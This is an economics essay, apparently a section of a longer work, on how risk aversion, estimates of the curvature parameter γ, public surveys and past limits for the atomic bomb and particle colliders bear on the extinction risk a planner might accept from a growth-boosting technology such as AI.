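Pettigrew's argument affects the cutoff even for someone who would never hasten extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and the future without a technology is worth 100 with probability 80 percent and −100 with probability 20 percent. The technology guarantees 100 if it doesn't kill everyone. The expected-utility cutoff is then 40 percent. Squaring the probability of the better outcome lowers the value of the future without the technology from 60 to 28 and raises the cutoff to 47 percent. A cautious planner accepts a higher risk of extinction in this case to avoid the −100 outcome, which is worse than extinction.

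### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of everyone

Jones acknowledged that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equally bad. A planner who instead squares the probability of survival, or takes the square root of total welfare, considers the same chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 19 percent of the population.

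According to Bommier and colleagues, Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn studied this attitude in the 1980s under the name catastrophe avoidance. A society with this attitude prefers a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same average number. This preference can conflict with fairness. For example, if Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, exactly one person dies. If each instead faces a separate 50 percent risk, they share the danger equally, which is fairer, but there is a one-in-four chance that both die.

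Concern for equal outcomes can support the same conclusion. The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends the opposite of catastrophe avoidance because a planner may dislike a world in which some people die and others live. If two people are in a boat, it is not absurd to prefer that both survive or both drown, rather than only one surviving. Applied to humanity, the same reasoning favors a one-in-ten chance of extinction over the certain loss of a tenth of the population, since extinction leaves nobody better off than anybody else. Few people would accept that, which suggests that equality between the living and the dead should count for very little at this scale.

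Mogensen found a further problem in deciding where to apply risk aversion. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so a planner who is risk-averse about totals flips it. But if each person squares the chance of getting 11, the flip is worth only 2.75 to each, and both would refuse. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require judging each person's prospects first. A planner who does that has no more reason than Jones's planner to fear extinction in particular, because a person's own prospects are the same whether or not the others die with her. Mogensen argues that this approach also fails when choices change who will exist, as choices about extinction always do.

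At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes, with no probabilities involved: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation may have nearly all of its history ahead of it. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater.

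For Jones's planner, the first 99 percent of deaths do 99 times as much harm as the last 1 percent. Taking the square root of total welfare only lowers their share of the loss to nine-tenths. For the last 1 percent to matter more, the planner would have to raise welfare to a power below about 0.15. The last 1 percent would also matter far more if future people counted in full. If the survivors restored the population within 1,000 years and humanity then lasted a million, the first 99 percent of deaths would destroy at most 0.1 percent of all future welfare, and the last 1 percent would destroy the rest.

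Someone may therefore think extinction is worse than Jones allows either because deaths are worse when they come together or because the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths. The second reason should be counted in the value assigned to extinction, not in the attitude to risk. If humanity's survival had additional value equal to all the welfare in the world without the technology, the cutoff for 10 percent growth would fall to 22 percent at γ = 1 and 2.5 percent at γ = 2, even with no risk aversion about totals.

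### Uncertainty about the probability itself

A planner has to compare the cutoff with the actual risk, which nobody knows. Under expected utility, this uncertainty doesn't matter for a one-time gamble. If two equally credible groups of experts put the risk at 1 and 8 percent, the planner uses the average, 4.5 percent. With γ = 2, her cutoff is 4.9 percent, so she goes ahead.

Many people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Under a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the planner judges each option by the least favourable of the probabilities she takes seriously. She would therefore use 8 percent and refuse. But the rule doesn't always favour refusal. Suppose that going without the technology carries a one-time extinction risk of its own, somewhere between 0 and 10 percent, which a successful launch would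 remove. The worst case is then 292 units of welfare without the technology and 314 with it, so she accepts.

The spread of opinion matters even under expected utility if the risk recurs every year. In Jones's first model, an annual risk of 1 percent for 40 years gives a total risk of 33 percent. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, the total is only 27.5 percent, because there is an even chance that the technology is harmless however long people use it. With this uncertainty, the planner at γ = 1 never stops using the technology, and the total risk climbs towards 50 percent. At γ = 2, the planner stops after 5 years instead of 4.5. A planner who follows the worst-case rule assumes an annual risk of 2 percent and never starts using the technology at either value of γ.

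## Evidence on the curvature parameter from choices people make

A planner who could raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year would accept an extinction risk of up to 36 percent if γ = 1, but less than 2 percent if γ = 3. Economists have estimated γ from the hours people work, how they invest and insure themselves, their answers to questions about happiness, and how much they pay for safety. The estimates range from 0.15 to more than 30. The highest come from financial markets and insurance, where behaviour seems to reflect much more than the falling value of extra consumption.

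### Hours of work

If a woman's only income is her wages and her hourly wage rises by 1 percent, an extra hour of work buys 1 percent more goods. But she is also richer, so each extra unit of consumption is worth γ percent less to her. The reward for an extra hour therefore changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ is above 1, the reward falls and she works less, and if γ is 3, she would cut her hours sharply.

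*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates of how people respond to wages and unearned income. The estimates covered men of working age, married women, retired people and poor families. The resulting values of γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

These figures would be too low if work made consumption more valuable, for example because people with jobs need cars and restaurant meals. Someone might then keep working as her wage rose even though her γ was high. Chetty looked at how much consumption falls when people stop working for reasons outside their control. It falls by less than 10 percent after a job loss, and by about the same amount after a long-term disability. Allowing for a drop of up to 15 percent raises the average γ only to 0.97. Working hours have fallen over the past century as wages rose,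 which suggests a somewhat higher γ, but still no more than about 2.

The method measures how quickly extra goods lose value to people as they consume more. It measures their attitude to risk too, but only if expected utility theory is correct. Chetty concluded that something other than this decline in value must explain most of the caution people show in financial markets. But the rate of decline is arguably the right thing to measure for Jones's planner, who needs to know what extra consumption is worth compared with staying alive.

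### Shares, insurance and gambles

Shares pay more on average than safe bonds, but they tend to do badly when people are already cutting back. The extra return that investors demand is roughly γ multiplied by the covariance between share returns and consumption growth, a measure of how much the two move together. Consumption varies little from year to year, so the covariance is small. If it is 0.002, and shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than bonds, γ has to be 30. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) reports that the observed gap in returns requires a γ of about 30 or more under expected utility theory. Someone with γ = 30 would turn down an even chance of losing 2.5 percent of their consumption or becoming infinitely rich. Few economists think this describes anyone's actual preferences, so they call the gap the equity premium puzzle.

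Insurance can give even stranger values. Suppose a driver who consumes $40,000 a year pays $100 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $500. If diminishing returns are her only reason, her γ must be about 120, because at a much lower γ a $500 loss would hardly change what a dollar is worth to her. She would then also refuse a bet with equal chances of losing $250 and becoming infinitely rich. As Chetty notes, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that under expected utility theory, anyone who is noticeably cautious about moderate bets must be absurdly cautious about large ones.

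Gambles over a whole income are more informative. Someone who would accept an even chance of doubling her income for life or losing a third of it has a γ below 2. Someone who refuses even when the possible loss is only a fifth has a γ above about 3.8. In 1997 Robert Barsky and colleagues published older Americans' answers to questions of this kind, and Chetty lists their study among those that found much more risk aversion than he did. But the choices were hypothetical. According to Layard and colleagues, a study of a television game show, where the money was real, found that contestants behaved almost as if γ were zero. Expected utility theory predicts roughly this behavior when prizes are small compared with lifetime income.

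Chetty suggests one reason why people may be more cautious about moderate losses than about large ones. A family with a mortgage can't easily cut its spending on housing, so a moderate loss of income falls entirely on food, clothes and holidays. After a large loss, the family would move to a cheaper house and spread the cuts across housing and everything else. If he is right, γ is higher for moderate changes in income than for the enormous ones in Jones's model.

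### The meta-analysis

The largest synthesis of this literature is Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova's (2025) *Relative Risk Aversion*, which combines 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. The studies all infer risk aversion from how consumption moves with the returns on savings, and separate it from people's willingness to shift consumption between years. An earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports very high raw averages of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance.

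Publication bias explains most of the excess. A negative γ makes no sense in these models, so researchers are less likely to report an estimate that is far too low by chance than one that is far too high. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also collected 446 values that other researchers had assumed rather than estimated. The most common of these was 10, compared with 1 among the estimates.

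Elminejad and colleagues point out that an average of 1 does not show that logarithmic utility is correct. In the CRRA family, γ also measures how much people dislike consumption that varies over time, and the evidence on saving suggests a value of about 3 for that.

### Reported life satisfaction

Layard and colleagues estimated γ from people's ratings of their happiness or life satisfaction instead of from choices. They used six large surveys, with about 212,000 answers from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They looked for the γ that best described how the ratings rose with household income, after adjusting for age, sex, education, marriage, employment, country and year.

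The best overall estimate was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. Separate estimates from the six surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. At 1.26, an extra dollar adds about 18 times as much utility for someone on $20,000 a year as for someone on $200,000. In Jones's model, the confidence interval corresponds to cutoffs between 13 and 22 percent, a narrower range than other methods produce.

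That precision depends on how people use the rating scale. A person who rates her life at 9 out of 10 has little room left to report an improvement, so the scale itself could make extra income seem to matter less at higher incomes. Layard and colleagues tested for this and found some compression near the top, but correcting for it lowered γ only to 1.24. They also excluded people whose incomes were unusually high or low given their other characteristics, because they believed many of these incomes were mismeasured or temporary.

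A more important limitation here is that they compared people within the same country and year. Someone who earns twice as much as her neighbours may be happier partly because she is ahead of them. A technology that made everyone richer would leave her no further ahead. Layard and colleagues say that their results do not show how happiness changes as a whole society grows richer.

### Values that experts and governments use

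In 2018 Moritz Drupp and three other economists published a survey of experts on how to weigh costs and benefits in the distant future. The experts' mean value for γ was 1.35 and their median was 1. Governments have chosen similar values. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a γ of 1 as part of the discount rate in its manual for appraising public projects. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget recommended 1.4 for comparing gains to rich and poor people. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that guidance and return to the 2003 edition, which sets no value.

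These numbers are partly ethical judgements about inequality, so they are weaker evidence of what consumption is worth to the consumer than the estimates are.

### How the value of life rises with income

None of these methods compares consumption with survival, which is the comparison at the centre of Jones's model. Data on what people pay for safety do. In the model, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in money. Suppose consumption rises by 1 percent. The utility of being alive, u(c), rises by 1/v percent, which is 0.17 percent when v = 6. The value of another dollar, u′(c), falls by γ percent. The money value of a year of life therefore rises by about

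γ + 1/v percent.

The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The model predicts an elasticity of about 1.2 at γ = 1, 2.2 at γ = 2 and 3.2 at γ = 3. If the average American's VSL is $10 million, someone who consumes half as much should have a VSL of $4.4 million at γ = 1, $2.1 million at γ = 2 and $0.9 million at γ = 3.

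Most measured elasticities are lower than any of these. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy) reviewed more than 60 studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.55, the person with half the average consumption would have a VSL of $6.8 million. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) surveyed the later evidence. Analyses that pool wage studies, including *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017), give elasticities of roughly 0.5 to 1. Studies that ask people what they would pay usually give less than 1 and often less than 0.5. One analysis that pooled such studies found an elasticity of about 1 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones.

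### Kaplow's puzzle

Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that an elasticity of the VSL below 1 contradicts the common view among financial economists that γ is well above 1, because the elasticity has to be at least as high as γ. If γ = 2 and one woman consumes twice as much as another, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the richer woman. Her life is at least as good, so she should pay at least four times as much for the same reduction in risk. An elasticity of 0.55 implies that she pays only about one and a half times as much. Subtracting 1/v from 0.55 gives a γ of about 0.4, even lower than Chetty's average.

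One proposed solution is that people can change how much they work. Evans and Smith built a model in which someone who faces an unexpected medical bill can work more, though a commitment such as a mortgage affects her response. Hammitt and colleagues report that in this model the elasticity need not exceed γ if people can vary their hours or if consumption and work are closely enough linked.

Measured income may also be a poor guide to consumption. Many people with high earnings in a given year are earning more than usual and don't spend all of the extra income. If consumption is only half a percent higher when income is 1 percent higher, an elasticity of 0.55 with respect to income becomes 1.1 with respect to consumption, and the implied γ rises to about 0.9. This would remove most of the conflict with the evidence from hours of work, but it would not support a γ of 2 or 3.

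The best support for higher values comes from following one society as it grows richer. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated the VSL of American workers for each decade from 1940 to 1980, and Hammitt and colleagues calculated an elasticity of 1.5 to 2 from those estimates. Surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 gave an elasticity of 3.

Hammitt and colleagues found that the VSL in Taiwan rose fivefold between 1982 and 1997 while household earnings rose by 60 percent, which implies an elasticity between about 2 and 5. But they doubted that income caused the whole increase. A worker's measured VSL depends on the job she chose from those available to her, and the available jobs changed a great deal as the risk of death at work fell by almost half. They therefore estimated a VSL for each worker in each year and examined how it varied with household income and personal characteristics.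 This gave an elasticity between 0.65 and 0.91.

| Evidence | Elasticity of the VSL | γ that fits if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage studies pooled by Viscusi and Aldy | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Taiwan, comparing workers | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Taiwan, growth over time | 2–5 | 1.8–4.8 |
| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–2 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 | 3 | 2.8 |

Studies over time seem to suit the extinction gamble better, since a transformative technology would make a whole society richer. This is debatable, because societies that grow richer also become older, better educated and less used to early death, and any of these changes might make people pay more for safety at a given income.

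The elasticity also determines whether the planner in Jones's first model ever stops using AI. With growth of 10 percent and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. If the VSL rises exactly in proportion to consumption, v stays at 6 and the planner never stops.

### From estimates to cutoffs

The next table converts estimates of γ into cutoffs for the one-time gamble in which the technology raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and doesn't lengthen lives. The third column extends Jones's calculation to values of γ that he did not report. At γ = 0.8 or below, the cutoff is 100 percent even though consumption is finite at every date. When γ is 0.71, for example, utility eventually grows by 0.29 × 10, or 2.9 percent a year, which is faster than the effective discount rate of 2 percent, so total welfare with the technology is infinite.

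The last column repeats the calculation assuming that consumption beyond ten times today's level adds nothing to anyone's well-being. Ten times the American average is about $400,000 per person per year. Some people do live on that much, but surveys rarely reach them. With growth of 10 percent, average consumption reaches that level in 23 years, compared with 115 years at 2 percent.

| Basis for γ | γ | δ*, no limit to useful consumption | δ*, nothing gained beyond ten times today's |
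|---|---|---|---|
| VSL in wage studies | 0.38 | 100% | 24% |
| Hours of work, average | 0.71 | 100% | 17% |
| Almost logarithmic utility | 1.01 | 35% | 12% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.26 | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Average in the 2018 expert survey | 1.35 | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| Growiec and Prettner's preferred value | 1.5 | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Hours of work, upper limit | 2 | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Saving over time | 3 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
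| Within the range for finance | 4 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Top of the range for finance | 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Evidence from hours of work and life satisfaction on how fast the value of extra consumption falls mostly points to a γ between about 0.7 and 1.3, with 2 as an upper limit. Taken at face value, it supports cutoffs of 17 percent or more, well above the 2 to 5 percent that Jones's model gives at γ = 2 and 3. Higher estimates of γ come mainly from financial data, saving behavior and the growth of the VSL over time.

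But the last column varies much less than the third. Consumption beyond ten times today's level accounts for more than four-fifths of the acceptable risk at γ = 0.71, two-thirds at γ = 1.01, and only about 14 percent at γ = 2. A planner who doubts that the same curve continues to $2 million a year can therefore reject the very high cutoffs while accepting all the studies' findings about ordinary incomes.

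### Fifty-fold gains

After 40 years of growth at 10 percent, average American consumption would be about $2.2 million a year. Layard and colleagues' chart of happiness and household income in the United States runs only to about $150,000. The studies of working hours mostly involve much smaller differences in pay, and those of insurance choices involve a few hundred dollars. All of them estimate the slope of the utility function near today's incomes. The CRRA formula extends these estimates to incomes 50 or a million times as high by assuming that γ never changes, which none of these studies tested.

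Estimates of γ could be too high or too low. If Chetty's account of mortgages and other commitments is right, those based on moderate losses of income exaggerate γ for very large changes, and the true cutoffs are higher. New goods are another reason to expect higher cutoffs. A millionaire today can buy only what already exists, so her satisfaction may be a poor guide to life in a society that has spent decades inventing goods for rich people.

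On the other hand, some of what money buys is an advantage over other people, such as a house in the best street or a place at a famous university. These things stay scarce when everyone's income rises 50-fold. Much of a millionaire's comfort comes from other people's work, which is cheap for her only because they earn so much less. (Machines might do that work if the technology is as capable as Jones supposes.) Both points suggest that a person gains less when everyone's consumption rises than when only her own rises by the same amount.

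A planner who is unsure about γ has to average welfare across its possible values, rather than average the cutoffs. If she thinks γ = 1 and γ = 3 are equally likely, and both utility functions have the same height and slope at today's consumption, averaging welfare gives a cutoff of 24 percent. Averaging the cutoffs of 36 and 1.9 percent would give only 19 percent. The welfare average gives a higher cutoff because the gain is so much larger if γ is 1 that this case makes up most of the sum. If consumption beyond ten times today's level adds nothing to welfare, her cutoff falls to 7.4 percent.

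## Evidence from surveys and from limits set on past technologies

Psychologists have asked people about human extinction, and scientists have occasionally had to decide how small a chance of destroying the world was acceptable. Unlike choices about working hours or car insurance, this evidence concerns extinction directly. Much of it suggests more caution than Jones's planner shows, but very little of that caution has to do with γ.

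### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Jones's planner sees nothing special in the death of the last survivors. To find out whether ordinary people agree, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was greater in badness, the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent or the step from 80 percent to everyone. (They chose 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible.)

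Only 23 percent of the British participants who answered this second question thought the step to extinction was greater. Other participants saw altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole study in the United States.

| Version of the question | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
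| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37 percent in the basic version to 77 percent in the last. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, it was already 86 percent in the basic version.

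Schubert and colleagues concluded that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future unless someone mentions it. They also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggested that careful thought might lead others to the same view. That is possible, but the reminder in the fourth version included the main consideration for that view and none against it.

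These answers can be translated into cutoffs. In Jones's model, the first 80 percent of deaths do four times as much harm as the last 20 percent. The second step is greater only if the end of humanity involves a further loss worth more than 60 percent of the welfare of everyone now alive, since 20 + 60 = 80. Adding a loss of exactly 60 percent to Jones's calculation for a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent lowers the cutoff from 36 to 26 percent at γ = 1, and from 4.9 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2. If respondents otherwise agree with Jones's model, those who gave the majority answer should therefore have cutoffs above these lower figures, and those who gave the minority answer should have cutoffs below them. We can't tell how far below, because respondents said only which step was greater.

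### One large accident or many small ones

Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of catastrophe aversion, the preference for a known number of deaths over a gamble with the same average. They found more evidence against it than for it. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show people preferring the gamble, three show them preferring the known number, and three are mixed.

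In one of the studies, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Sixty-seven percent thought the separate accidents were worse, and only 20 percent thought the single accident was. In another, 53 people chose how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one preferred to give everyone the same small dose, although treating only half the islanders more thoroughly would have made the number of deaths more predictable. They almost always chose the option they considered fairer, so their answers may reflect a dislike of abandoning particular people rather than an attitude to catastrophes.

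Wording can reverse the result. When Tversky and Kahneman described two disease programmes in terms of deaths, 78 percent of people preferred the gamble, but when they described the same programmes in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred the certain outcome. The type of hazard also seems to matter, since one of the three results in favour of catastrophe aversion came from a study of nuclear accidents.

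Rheinberger's own study of road deaths measured this attitude. People responded as if the harm from an accident grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so ten times as many deaths were only about seven times as bad. Applied to all of humanity, this would make a 10 percent chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 6.5 percent of the population. But the choices in the road study involved between one and six deaths a year, and most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. These findings are not a reliable guide to a catastrophe that kills billions and leaves no one to recover.

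### What risks people say they would accept

Survey researchers rarely ask how much extinction risk people would accept, but a 2025 survey of 933 Australians included a similar question. Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist who worked on the survey, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that half the respondents would turn down a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life if these came with even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe from AI. The refusals are more striking because the question concerned catastrophe rather than extinction, and most catastrophes would leave survivors.

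A high γ cannot explain these refusals, because it lowers the value of extra consumption and the main personal benefit here is extra years of life. Under the formula Bostrom applied to people now alive, someone with 40 years left who is offered 20 more should accept a risk of up to 33 percent if all years count equally. To refuse a 1 percent risk, she would have to value humanity's survival at least as much as 1,940 extra years of her own life. Otherwise, extra years would have to lose value so quickly that the exponent a in Bostrom's formula was below 0.025, a small fraction of the usual estimates from health economics. It seems more likely that many respondents did not believe in the benefit, or did not think anyone should be making such an offer. Noetel reports that only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

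Another question in the same survey does provide evidence about γ. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If the catastrophe is extinction and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent without lengthening lives, Jones's planner with γ = 2 gets 325 units of welfare from launching at once and 335 from waiting. With γ = 1, the planner gets 522 from launching at once and 511 from waiting, so launching at once is better. The two options are equally good when γ is about 1.15. On these assumptions, the majority's answer counts against logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but it is equally compatible with the 1.26 from studies of life satisfaction and with a γ of 2 or 3. Someone who cares about future generations would also want to wait, whatever their γ.

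Aaronson would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 0.02, which he calls his "Faust parameter", in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. This is only one man's judgement, but named people rarely state a cutoff. If v is 6 and the catastrophe is extinction, the cutoff implies that he values those answers as much as a permanent rise in everyone's consumption of 13 percent if γ = 1, or 15 percent if γ = 3. Even someone who knew his own cutoff exactly could not work out his γ from it.

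### Why stated numbers are unstable

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. These figures don't measure how much risk people find acceptable, because someone may think a 10 percent risk is dreadful and still put healthcare first, especially if she doubts that governments can do much to reduce it.

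The answers also changed easily. When the researchers first asked a group of Americans the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, their median answer for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. But they gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the control group did. Training people to multiply probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent.

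In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the highest priority, and the median respondent wanted 11 percent of the world's income to go to it. In another, people ranking eight issues placed it sixth on average, below law and order. A utility function requires one consistent ranking of outcomes. These results suggest that many people have no such ranking for extinction until a researcher asks, and that their answers then depend on the question.

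Not everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. About two-thirds of Coleman and colleagues' American participants said it would be bad if humanity died out within a century, 7 percent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. A planner who gives extinction a utility of zero and the present world a utility of 6 assumes that the minority is wrong.

### Estimates of how likely extinction is

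Far more surveys have measured how likely people think human extinction is than what probability of it they would accept. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best known survey of likelihood, which put differently worded questions about extinction to 2,778 AI researchers. On one question, the median answer was a 5 percent probability, and the mean 16.2 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability above 10 percent.

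A planner who trusted all these researchers equally would use their mean estimate of 16.2 percent. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent without lengthening lives, this estimate would be just below the cutoff of 16.9 percent at γ = 1.26 and far above the cutoff of 4.9 percent at γ = 2. If AI also halved mortality, the estimate would be well below the cutoff of 29 percent at γ = 2. But the comparison is loose, because humanity could survive a permanent loss of power, and welfare in such a world might be positive or negative.

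The estimates are open to doubt. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions presupposed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The choice of respondents also matters. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). People who consider extinction likely may not be very concerned about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine *The Argument*, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

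### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. The reaction could then spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this could not happen, and in 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. Burning nitrogen releases energy, but hot gas loses energy as radiation, so the fire spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss. They found that the loss was always greater. The margin was smallest, a factor of only about 1.6, at a temperature far above what the bombs of the time could produce. They thought a runaway reaction unlikely but recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

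Their report does not give an acceptable probability. The novelist Pearl Buck attributed one to Arthur Compton, who had led part of the bomb project, in a 1959 magazine article. By her account, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. (Some later accounts give one in three million, which is nine times stricter.) Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability, since the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. In his memoir, Compton had written that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity.

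If the number is genuine, it was a very cautious limit for someone who counted only the living. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than that on an average day, so a planner like Jones's would have accepted the risk to end the war one day sooner. Compton's limit makes sense if he thought the end of humanity was far worse than the deaths it would involve, and the limit has nothing to do with how fast extra consumption loses value.

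### Particle colliders

Physicists faced the question again in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Critics feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself and destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars do not explode unusually often. They used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk, which both groups at first considered reassuring enough by themselves. The group at the European laboratory CERN obtained a bound of about 1 in 50 million, while the most conservative bound from the group appointed by Brookhaven was about 1 in 100,000.

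In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to the bounds that physicists had accepted for the risk of disaster at RHIC. With six billion people alive, a probability of 1 in 50 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 means up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, the extinction risk should be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even with no value placed on future generations. He did not think RHIC was dangerous, because theoretical arguments implied a much lower risk than the bounds alone did. He complained that the physicists had judged a number acceptable after calculating it. He wanted society to agree on the limit beforehand and to involve experts with no stake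 in the experiment.

CERN's 2008 safety review of its Large Hadron Collider relied on the same kind of evidence. Cosmic rays hitting Earth have already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme of collisions many thousands of times. The reviewers concluded that there was no danger and set no numerical limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later pointed out a problem with all very small probabilities like these. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake, a calculated risk of one in a billion is a poor estimate of the real risk, which depends mostly on how likely disaster is if the argument is wrong.

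The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied ordinary cost–benefit analysis to RHIC in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure of about $100,000 per person. If the annual risk of extinction was 1 in 10 million, the expected cost was $60 million a year. Given his rough guess at the value of the research, this made the collider not worth running. At $1 million per life, the expected cost would have been $600 million a year. The calculation required a probability of extinction and values for human life and the research, but not γ.

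### Small benefits and small risks

Posner did not need a value for γ because the benefit was small. If a technology permanently raises consumption by a small proportion x, the cutoff is about x/v for every value of γ. For example, if it would raise everyone's consumption by 0.01 percent and v is 6, a planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 0.0001/6, or 1 in 60,000. Raising γ from 1 to 3 changes this figure by only about one part in 10,000, so a regulator who set this limit might have any of the values of γ that economists have estimated.

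The same rule can be used in reverse to find the smallest permanent benefit that would justify each risk scientists have discussed. The table uses v = 6 and American consumption of $56,000 a year. With an effective discount rate of 2 percent, a risk h that recurs every year is about as bad as a one-time risk of h/0.02. The last two rows use this conversion, and the one for AI is explained below.

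| Extinction risk | Smallest benefit that justifies it, per American per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, once (Brookhaven group's most conservative bound) | $3.40 |
| 3 in a million, once (Compton) | $1.00 |
| 1 in 50 million, once (CERN group's bound) | 0.7 cents |
| 1 in 100 million every year (Russell's limit for AI) | 17 cents |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ every year (Kent) | Under two millionths of a cent |

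Even if all eight billion people consumed as much as Americans do, Kent's limit would rule out an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ for any benefit worth less than about $130 a year to the whole world. By this measure, the limit doesn't seem extreme for a project with modest benefits. But applying it to a technology that might multiply incomes would imply that the end of humanity is astronomically worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

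### Engineering standards and limits for AI

Engineers already work to numerical limits. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online collection of such standards, gives the American limit for catastrophic failure in an airliner as less than one in a billion per hour of flight. A bridge designed to last 75 years may have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of failure over its life. The collection's author argues that many people accept probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and recommends that people managing AI risks learn from those industries.

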